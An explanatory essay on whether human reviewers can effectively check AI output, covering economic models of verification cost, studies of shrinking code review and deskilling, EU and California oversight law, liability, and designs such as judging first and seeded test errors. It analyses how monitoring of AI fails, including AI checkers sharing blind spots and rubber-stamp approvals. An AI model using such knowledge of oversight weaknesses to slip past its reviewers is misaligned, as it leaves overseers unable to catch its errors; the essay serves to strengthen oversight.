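Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe this problem as a race between two costs. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) They place tasks on a scale from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. For a task at point *i*,

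cost to automate = *i* ÷ *K*

cost to verify = *w* × *t* ÷ *S*.

*K* combines computing power with the knowledge an AI can draw on, *w* is the wage, *S* is the reviewer's experience, and *t* is how long it takes to find out whether a result is right. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a venture capital investment can take years to succeed or fail, and whoever approved it is responsible the whole time. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often see a problem before it happens.

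A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than paying a person to do it. It can afford to verify the result if checking costs less than the firm has budgeted for it. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that cost little enough to automate minus the share that the firm can afford to verify.

Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, AI can do 60 more cheaply than people can, and a firm can afford to have people check 50. If 35 tasks are in both groups, the gap between the two totals is 10 percentage points, but the firm would automate 25 tasks that it couldn't afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from tasks like these 25, but use the gap as a rough measure of it.

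The two thresholds divide work into four zones. The names are theirs, and the examples show how the zones might look at a bank:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | *Safe industrial zone:* adding up an applicant's income from bank statements | *Runaway risk zone:* writing a ten-year lending strategy |
| **Expensive to automate** | *Human artisan zone:* mending a leaking pipe at a branch | *Pure tacit zone:* preparing a new manager to lead a branch |

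An AI can write a plausible lending strategy in minutes, but the bank may not know for years whether it was any good. Competition gives the bank a reason to use it anyway, especially if other people would bear much of the loss.

### Why the arrangement may not last

Catalini and colleagues call the human-in-the-loop arrangement unstable because using it reduces the supply of people who can do the checking. They give two reasons. The first, the "missing junior loop", is that people become experts by doing routine work, which is the work firms automate first. In the simplest version of their model, experience grows with practice and fades at a constant rate *d*, so it settles at

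*S* = (time in real work + time in simulated practice) ÷ *d*.

Suppose people spend half their time on work that builds skill and lose a tenth of their experience each year. Their experience settles at the equivalent of five years' full-time practice. If AI then takes over four-fifths of that work, their experience falls towards one year. After ten years it is about two and a half, and checking costs twice as much at the same wage. The formula leaves out what people learn by checking, though, and a reviewer who investigates the errors she finds presumably learns something.

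The second reason, the "codifier's curse", concerns people who are already experts. When a loan officer overrides a score and types her justification, she creates training data for the next scoring system. She might prefer to keep her knowledge to herself, but the bank can buy similar knowledge from another officer, so she may as well take the pay. This problem matters less for oversight than the first, because if the new system has learned what she knows, it makes fewer of the errors she used to catch.

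A firm that runs short of experts may use AI to check AI. Catalini and colleagues distrust this because the two systems may have the same blind spots. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and a second AI misses a tenth of the errors it is able to recognise. Five errors get through if it can recognise them all, but 23 get through if 20 of the 50 come from a misunderstanding that both systems share. The firm would report in both cases that it had checked every output.

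Their model assumes that this penalty is large, without measuring it. In Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, an AI classifier stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did. An AI checker with some shared blind spots may still be much better than a tired person.

### A fixed number of hours

Even if reviewers' skill doesn't decline, the working day limits how much they can check. Five reviewers who each work eight hours have a total of 2,400 minutes. If 50 items arrive in a day, they can spend 48 minutes on each, but if 105 arrive, they can spend only about 23. To keep spending 48 minutes per item, the team would need 10 or 11 people, or it would have to let 55 items through unread. Better pay for vigilance might stop reviewers from wasting time, but the total time available would stay the same.

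One software company had an increase of almost exactly this size. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a mid-sized firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. Ten months later, output per engineer was 2.09 times its earlier level. Other things at the company were also changing, so the researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI itself accounted for a 1.46-fold increase.

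The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. These are the approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
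| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more code than ever, but the number of changes that no person reviewed still rose ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. Some of these approvals may have been given without a real check, but a correct change may need no comment, and about half of all pull requests were already approved without one before the increase.

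Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient with AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had looked at them. This suggests review became thinner because of the volume of code, not because reviewers trusted AI.

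Studies of public code on GitHub show a similar but less consistent pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in 332 active projects, people typically reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, by about eight percentage points, but the gap wasn't consistent when the results were weighted by contributor. People may work harder on the AI code they do review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

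The company's quality figures didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that engineers merged stayed flat, and so did the share that reversed an earlier change. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a more lenient check would also keep it steady. The reversal rate is better evidence, since careless approvals should lead to more reversals. Automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, as they covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. It's also possible that the human reviews that disappeared had never caught much.

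But engineers reverse a change only when somebody notices that it is faulty, and they may repair it instead. According to He and colleagues, quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage. Catalini and colleagues would expect the damage to stay hidden for a while, so the flat figures don't refute their theory. The theory is also hard to test for the same reason, because any firm that seems to be doing well could be accumulating hidden faults.

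The company was also unusually well suited to AI, because its engineers could spend as much as they wanted on AI tools and it had a lot of new code. AI raised output much less in its older projects.

### More code, few more releases

When AI produces more work than people can handle, that work doesn't always go out unchecked. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted successive AI tools. Developers who had adopted all of the tools, up to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more code changes than before. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install.

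Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their formula, with one stage and equal weight on AI output *X* and human effort *H*,

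final output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI output and human effort both start at 1, doubling AI output alone raises final output by 21%. Unlimited AI output with the same human effort would raise it by only 26% from the starting level. The first doubling therefore provides about four-fifths of the gain possible from AI output alone. After that, final output can grow much more only if people do more or AI takes over their part.

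This supports the claim that people have become the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that checking is the reason. Developers may instead have had few ideas worth releasing, or put more changes into each release. Customers can be a bottleneck too. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release.

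The result also makes Catalini's runaway risk look less immediate, since code that never reaches users can't do them much harm. But a firm can also merge code with less human review, as happened at the company in He's paper, which had a public target for merged code.

### Skills that fade without use

Concern about reviewers' skill is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants where operators now watched a machine run a process they used to run by hand. Designers automated the work because they thought people were unreliable, then left people to handle whatever the designers couldn't automate. Operators had to take over when something went wrong, which is when the job is hardest, after long periods without practice, and better automation gave them even less practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to monitor an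 automated plant had learned by running it manually, but their successors would not have that experience.

A 2025 colonoscopy study gives some evidence that experts can lose skill in this way. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% after. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention.

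But this was a before-and-after comparison, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. It also measured how well doctors found adenomas without AI, not how often they caught the AI's mistakes. The two skills probably overlap, because a doctor who no longer notices a subtle growth can't tell that the AI has missed it. The study is therefore fairly direct evidence for Bainbridge's first worry, that people who have the skill will lose it, but it provides no evidence about her second, that others will never acquire it.

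### Skills that never form

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI keeps people from learning in the first place. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers did two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the correct code at any time. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

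Engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. The assistant saved them only about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Engineers without it ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which is probably how they learned.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who had it write or debug their code averaged below 40%, while those who asked it to explain concepts and then mostly wrote the code themselves averaged at least 65%. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable engineers may simply have asked better questions.

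Other experiments had similar results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a set of coding tasks, and students without it scored 69%. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of those without it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that students who used coding agents were productive but understood their code less well, which made that code harder for them to extend.

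An earlier study, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no such harm. Beginners at after-school coding camps worked faster and better with an AI code generator, and did no worse when they later worked without it. AI tools did much less of the work then, so learners may have had to do more of the thinking themselves.

All of these experiments were short. Shen and Tamkin tested people minutes after the task, and an engineer who uses the same library for a year may catch up. The results are good evidence that people learn less about a task when they delegate it, but weaker evidence that a generation of engineers will be unable to review code.

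Selection may also protect the supply of experts. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and looked for signs of AI use in how they practised. Among newer users who had qualified for a major contest that bans AI, those whose practice showed the largest increase in these signs tended to do better without AI. Yao suggests that qualifying screened out people who used AI to avoid practising and admitted those who used it to practise better. Employers could screen reviewers in the same way, but this would only work if there were enough skilled people to select.

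### Fewer beginners

Beginners also need jobs to learn in. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

AI may not be the only cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology firms cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both would have hurt young programmers in particular, even without AI. But the earlier study found the decline mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace work, while employment was stable or growing where they mostly use it to assist them. General economic conditions don't easily explain that pattern, although the two groups of occupations may differ in other ways.

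Even if AI caused the whole 19% fall in junior employment, the loss of future reviewers could be smaller than 19%, because some of these people may enter the occupation later or learn in another job. If the gap lasted for decades and nobody made up for it, there might eventually be about a fifth fewer experts. At the company He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer doubled in about a year, so for the next few years the volume of work looks like a bigger problem than the shortage of beginners. The shortage would take longer to fix, because companies can't hire enough people with ten years' experience if too few started ten years ago.

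### Cheaper checks and simulated practice

The cost of checking can also fall, as it did with automatic tests for the Bun rewrite and proofs in Lean. Catalini and colleagues accept that firms can use AI safely where a result is easy to check, even if nobody understands how the AI produced it. Their formula implies that revealing errors five times sooner lowers the cost of checking as much as five times as much experience would. Better tools could therefore make up for all the lost practice in the example above.

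These tools still rely on what the reviewer knows. An engineer who has never dealt with a faulty billing system may not think to test how billing software handles a refund.

Simulated practice could teach her. In the example above, people spent one-tenth of their time on work that builds skill but needed to spend half to stay at their old level. They would have to make up the difference, two days a week, with simulations as instructive as real work. That is expensive, and an employer that pays for it may lose the trained employee to a competitor. In a traditional apprenticeship, beginners' routine work helped pay for their training.

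AI may make practice more efficient. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more in less time than students in an active-learning classroom. The tutor was designed to make students do the reasoning themselves. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about Catalini's work, suggests that practising with AI could compress years of experience into months, but gives no measurements.

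A simulation can be useful for training even if it is imperfect. Catalini and colleagues argue that simulation can't prepare people for the work that machines can't yet do, because a machine can learn any task that can be simulated perfectly. But airline pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never face in flight, and a bank could train officers on an archive of its scoring system's past mistakes. Like routine work, this practice wouldn't prepare the officers for every new type of error.

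Catalini and colleagues haven't fitted their model to data, so it can't be used to predict how serious the shortage will be. They don't estimate how quickly experience fades or how much each year of it reduces the cost of checking, and they take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given. In practice, a shortage of reviewers would raise their pay and might attract more people to the work. Much of the widening gap also comes from the model's formulas, in which computing power lowers the cost of automation but doesn't affect the cost of human verification. If computing power also gives people better tools for checking, the gap may widen slowly or not at all. A firm can also limit how much work its agents submit so that reviewers can keep up.

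## What does the law require of the person who approves?

A company with too few reviewers may let the machine decide alone, or keep a reviewer who has no time to read the cases. Lawmakers have tried to prevent both. Some laws restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, so courts have to work out how much a person must do before a decision counts as human. Other laws require organisations to assign a competent person to oversee the machine.

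### Decisions made "solely" by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it seriously affects them, as a loan refusal does. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

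Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines finalised in 2018, EU data protection authorities say that a human click alone does not take a decision outside the rule. They call for oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise, a bank could escape the rule by having an officer press "accept" on every file. Laux and Ruschemeier still find the required level of involvement unclear, and they think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision.

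The leading ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency in the case. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision because any harm came from the lender's independent choice. The court disagreed, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons).

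Without this ruling, the lender could have argued that its loan officer made the decision, and the agency could have argued that the lender did, leaving neither bound by Article 22. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty now falls on the agency as well as the lender. The ruling did not ban credit scoring, and the court left a German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

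SCHUFA's test concerns how much the score influences the outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier read it to mean that a decision can count as automated even when the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. This reading makes the test hard to evade, but also hard to apply to a conscientious reviewer. Like Ana in the first section, a careful officer may agree with an accurate score nearly every time. The court gave no percentage at which relying on a score becomes drawing strongly on it. To show that she had not drawn strongly on the score, an officer would need evidence of what else she considered.

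The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had asked for evidence of this kind eight months earlier, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber claimed that a risk team in Cracow investigated each case by hand after its software raised an alert. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that Uber failed to show that this review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody could point to cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its final decision on that conversation.

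So Uber had to prove that its reviewers did something, and only Uber had the records to prove it. The court also ordered Uber to give drivers the personal data behind the deactivations so that they could check it. According to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency, the court rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information that would help explain the decisions.

On the same day, the court ruled on a similar claim against Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator lists what the drivers wanted to see, including a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and information about how Ola allocated journeys. Privacy International, a campaign group, reports that both companies had to disclose the information behind such scores and profiles. This access gives drivers a chance to catch errors that the risk team missed. A driver may know that a suspicious detour was due to a road closure,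 which the risk team might never find out.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps a similar test but restricts solely automated decisions less. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act lets companies automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

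A British lender therefore has less reason to employ a token reviewer, because it can admit that its decisions are automated. Its staff can instead review the cases of people who say that something is wrong, where errors are probably more common. The drawback is that this depends on applicants complaining, and one who doesn't know that the bank used the wrong year's income may just accept the refusal.

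### Competent overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in credit, hiring and education. It divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

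Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At the loan desk, the software company would be responsible for providing a screen that lets the officer question the score, and the bank would be responsible for choosing an officer who is able and allowed to do so.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act puts the duty concerning automation bias on the provider alone, although much of the bias comes from conditions at the deployer, such as workload. A software company can't stop a bank from giving each officer 200 files a day. They argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers must also address the bias.

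Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will treat the duty as mere notification and just put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. In the experiments described earlier, such general warnings did little. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that providers must check whether their measures work. They would like the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research.

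The duty will be hard to enforce on either reading. One wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, because an attentive reviewer can make the same mistake. Proving it would require evidence from many decisions, or an experiment that re-creates the reviewer's working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on experts who examine those conditions, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention.

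The right decision may also be unclear. In an example from Langer and colleagues, a hiring system selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview. Its provider treats the system as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who approved the list might have deferred to the machine, or she might have reasonably decided that a difference of one person meant little.

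The Act mentions only the bias towards following a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier note that this could encourage providers to design systems that people override too often. Overrides can also do harm, as the bail judges showed. But if lawmakers value human control as well as accuracy, they may have chosen to tolerate some mistaken overrides.

Providers can also avoid Article 14 by judging that their system poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to influence an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this exception because people may rely on such a system anyway. The Act doesn't allow the exception for systems that profile individuals, which would include most loan-scoring systems.

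None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but were postponed by an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Complying with them won't settle whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies, because a bank could train its officers properly and still draw strongly enough on a score to trigger it.

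### California's rules on care and dismissal

American states have tended to regulate particular kinds of decisions. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which covers medical insurance, is one of the most specific laws about what a reviewer must look at. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, and must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where relevant, and the patient's individual circumstances.

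The law has applied since 1 January 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law. Like Medicare's pilot, it leaves insurers free to automate approvals. When an insurer refuses care, its letter to the treating doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Insurers normally have five business days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases. But the law sets no minimum time for the review, so an insurer could give its doctors a few seconds for each file and claim that they had considered everything in it. The state's regulator would have to detect such rushed reviews during an inspection.

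On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which applies from 1 July 2027. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the system's output if the reviewer can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the result.

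Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025, partly because it would have required notices about "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. Legislators also weakened the reviewer's duty in the new version before he signed it, and did the same to AB 1979, a law on clinical software he signed the same day. The earlier wording comes from an analysis for the California Legislature and from the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The final wording of the clinical law comes from GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026).

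| | Earlier draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline and dismissal | The reviewer conducts an independent investigation | The reviewer corroborates the decision, and may use the system's own data |
| Clinical decisions | The professional exercises independent judgement when approving | The clinic takes reasonable steps so that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise it |

Suppose software flags a warehouse worker for scanning 40 items an hour when the target is 60. The reviewer opens the scanning log, sees the same number, and corroborates the decision. If the scanner was faulty, the reviewer won't learn that from the log, but would from a short conversation with the worker. An independent investigation would probably have included that conversation. The law as signed allows the reviewer to interview witnesses but doesn't require it.

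The clinical law has a similar weakness, because a doctor who could reject the software's advice but never reads it still has the ability to exercise judgement. The law does forbid clinics from letting AI act on its own in any clinical function that legally requires a licence.

The dismissal law is stronger on proof. If someone shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline a worker, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Uber was in a similar position. But National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies" and gives workers no direct right to sue under it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If the authorities found one violation in ten, an employer would pay an average of $50 per skipped review, which may be less than the review costs. Public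 prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, so a large employer that routinely broke the law would risk much more.

### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they generally expect people to do things that, on the evidence, they do badly. He also argued that these policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency that would struggle to justify a faulty algorithm by itself can adopt it by promising that an official will check each result. Green proposed that agencies should have to show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that its form of oversight works, and then submit both to democratic review.

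One objection to Green's argument is that few laws rely on the reviewer alone. The AI Act also has requirements for accuracy, risk management and record-keeping, and California's insurance law requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically. Green's survey covers policies, so it can't show how many agencies would have dropped a bad system if they couldn't promise human review. Approving a system in advance also does little for the person whose case nobody anticipated. These objections don't remove the need for the evidence Green demands, because none of the laws described here requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

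The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, shares many of Green's doubts. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists 12 mistaken assumptions about human oversight and gives an example for each. Four of them bear directly on these laws:

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing is automated if a person supervises | Police in Durham, England, made the final decisions about suspects but frequently followed a reoffending score |
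| Reviewers have the authority to decide | An advisory group on the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 had no power to change how the regulator applied it |
| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice with simple explanations led to worse choices of antidepressant |
| Reviewers want to protect the people affected | Australian officials with targets for the number of welfare debt notices sent many out without proper review |

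Some of these examples are weaker evidence than others. The Durham case shows that officers agreed with the score, but it does not show that the score was wrong, and the exam advisers were not approving individual grades. The Australian case is the most troubling for lawmakers because the officials had the power and understanding to stop wrongful notices, but their managers rewarded them for speed. A law that requires only competence and authority would not have addressed that problem.

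The EDPS gives four conditions for effective oversight, based on work by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS also advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. This advice resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, but the EDPS presents its document as practical guidance rather than legal interpretation.

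### Who pays for an approved error?

Suppose a nurse approves a wrong dose suggested by a hospital's software and the patient is harmed. The patient might sue the nurse, the hospital or the software company. In many legal systems an employer has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, so the hospital and the software company will often be the ones disputing who pays.

Under existing California law, neither can defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026). Either might still argue that the nurse's failure to override the software was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm and can free the defendant from liability. AB 2575 would have ruled out that defence. It would also have protected health workers from retaliation for overriding a system or relying on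 it.

The California Hospital Association argued in *AB 2575 (Ortega) — Oppose* (2026) that hospitals use AI to assist clinicians, not to make decisions about care. National Nurses United (2026), whose members supported the bill, quoted the bill's sponsor as saying that most Californians want a nurse to make the final call. Both sides wanted the clinician to decide, but this also makes the clinician the easiest person to blame. Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, which leaves blaming the clinician available as a defence, though a court may still reject it.

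The EU has chosen nearly the opposite rule for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. If a defect injures someone, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same even if someone else's mistake contributed. The victim still has to show that the product was defective, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan.

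Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame in this way a *moral crumple zone*, in her 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person who had little control over an automated system protects its reputation by absorbing the blame when it fails.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The EDPS reports that US investigators faulted her distraction but also found that Uber had done too little to make sure she supervised the car. She fits the idea of a moral crumple zone only partly, because she could have watched the road. But decades of research had shown that people stop monitoring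 a machine that usually works, so Uber could have expected her attention to lapse.

The effect of liability on checking depends on what the liable person can change. A nurse with enough time and information may check more carefully if she could lose her licence. The evidence for this is weak. In the pilot experiment described earlier, telling people that they were accountable made no significant difference, though a laboratory instruction puts much less pressure on people than a lawsuit does. The EDPS also notes that reviewers may hesitate to override a system because they fear it will later prove to have been right.

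A nurse can't give herself more time to check software alerts, however much she fears being sued. Suppose a hospital allows 20 seconds for each alert. Hiring enough nurses to allow a minute would cost $300,000 a year and prevent $500,000 worth of injuries. If the hospital pays for the injuries, it gains $200,000 by hiring the nurses. If the nurses or their insurers pay, the hospital loses $300,000 by hiring more nurses, so making nurses liable shifts the blame to them without giving them more time to check.

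Making the hospital pay for everything would have a similar drawback, because the software company would have less reason to fix its errors. It makes more sense for each to pay for the part it controls, and for the nurse to answer only for failing to examine a case when she had the time and information to do so. A court could judge that only if the hospital had recorded how long she had and what she could see.

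## Which arrangements make the human check work?

A hospital that wants a nurse to catch more of an AI's errors can change what she sees first, what it rewards her for, which cases reach her, or what happens after she rejects a decision. All of these changes take time or money, and some can make the check look better without improving it.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If the nurse has to work out and commit to a dose before the software shows its own, she has something to compare the software's answer with. A step like this is a *cognitive forcing function*, which interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think the case through. Another is to have her explain why the software's answer could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and "diagnostic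 time-outs" for the same purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that people who had to go through a forcing function overrelied on the AI significantly less than people who simply saw explanations of its recommendations. But people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it, so an employer who chose the software its staff preferred might choose the wrong one. Forcing functions helped more for people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition").

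Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. All three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What* (2026) notes that forcing steps made automation bias worse in some studies, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. If doctors have to justify every recommendation they accept, they may soon start pasting in the same sentence each time.

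Judging first also gives up much of the time the machine was supposed to save. If a loan officer needs five minutes to reach her own decision, she will spend that long on every file, however good the machine's score is. Someone who has committed to an answer may also defend it. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 29% of the statements that participants rated as definitely false were true, so some people who judge first will overrule a machine that was right.

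When work is too large for a reviewer to produce her own version first, she can decide beforehand what a correct result has to do. For billing code, she might decide how it should treat a refund.

Making checking easier also helps. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. If a bank's software explains its income figure in a paragraph of text, the officer still has to find the tax return to check it. She can check the figure in seconds if the software opens the return at the right line.

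### Seeded errors

Seeded errors show how many errors a reviewer catches. A forcing step may make her think, but it doesn't measure this. Real bombs almost never appear in passengers' bags, so many airports routinely use *threat image projection*, software that inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a real bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain that airports use it to measure how well their security officers detect threats. Officers also see more targets than they otherwise would, and find out whether they missed one.

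Judging one person fairly takes many seeded errors. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results and drawing the images from a large library that represents the real threats. Difficulty also matters, because a knife is harder to see edge-on in a cluttered bag. Suppose a loan officer reviews 40 files a day and the bank seeds errors in 5% of them. At two seeded errors a day, the bank needs ten weeks to collect 100 results. If she catches 50 of the 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 40% to 60%.

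Seeded errors may also solve the pay problem described earlier, in which rewarding accuracy costs more and more as the AI improves. Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for each seeded error they correct. Let *ρ* be the share of files that the bank seeds and *b* the bonus. If an officer catches errors with probability *e*, at an effort cost of *e*²/2, her expected payoff per file is

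*ρbe* − *e*²/2.

Extra effort raises her expected bonus at a rate of *ρb* and her cost at a rate of *e*, so she chooses *e* = *ρb*. If the bank seeds 5% of files and pays a bonus of 10, she catches half of the errors. On average she earns a bonus of 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per file, and her effort costs her 0.125. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the bonus works equally well whether real errors are common or very rare.

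In the earlier example, the bonus is $100 and the bank spends an average of $2.50 per file. Rewarding each correct file instead would cost the bank $5,000 per file when the AI is wrong once in 1,000. But if real errors are that rare, the officer catches only about one per 2,000 files, so the bank spends roughly $5,000 in bonuses for each real error caught. If a typical error does less than $5,000 of harm, the checks aren't worth making.

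The bank must pay for correcting the error, not for rejecting the file. Otherwise she could reject everything, collect every bonus and examine nothing.

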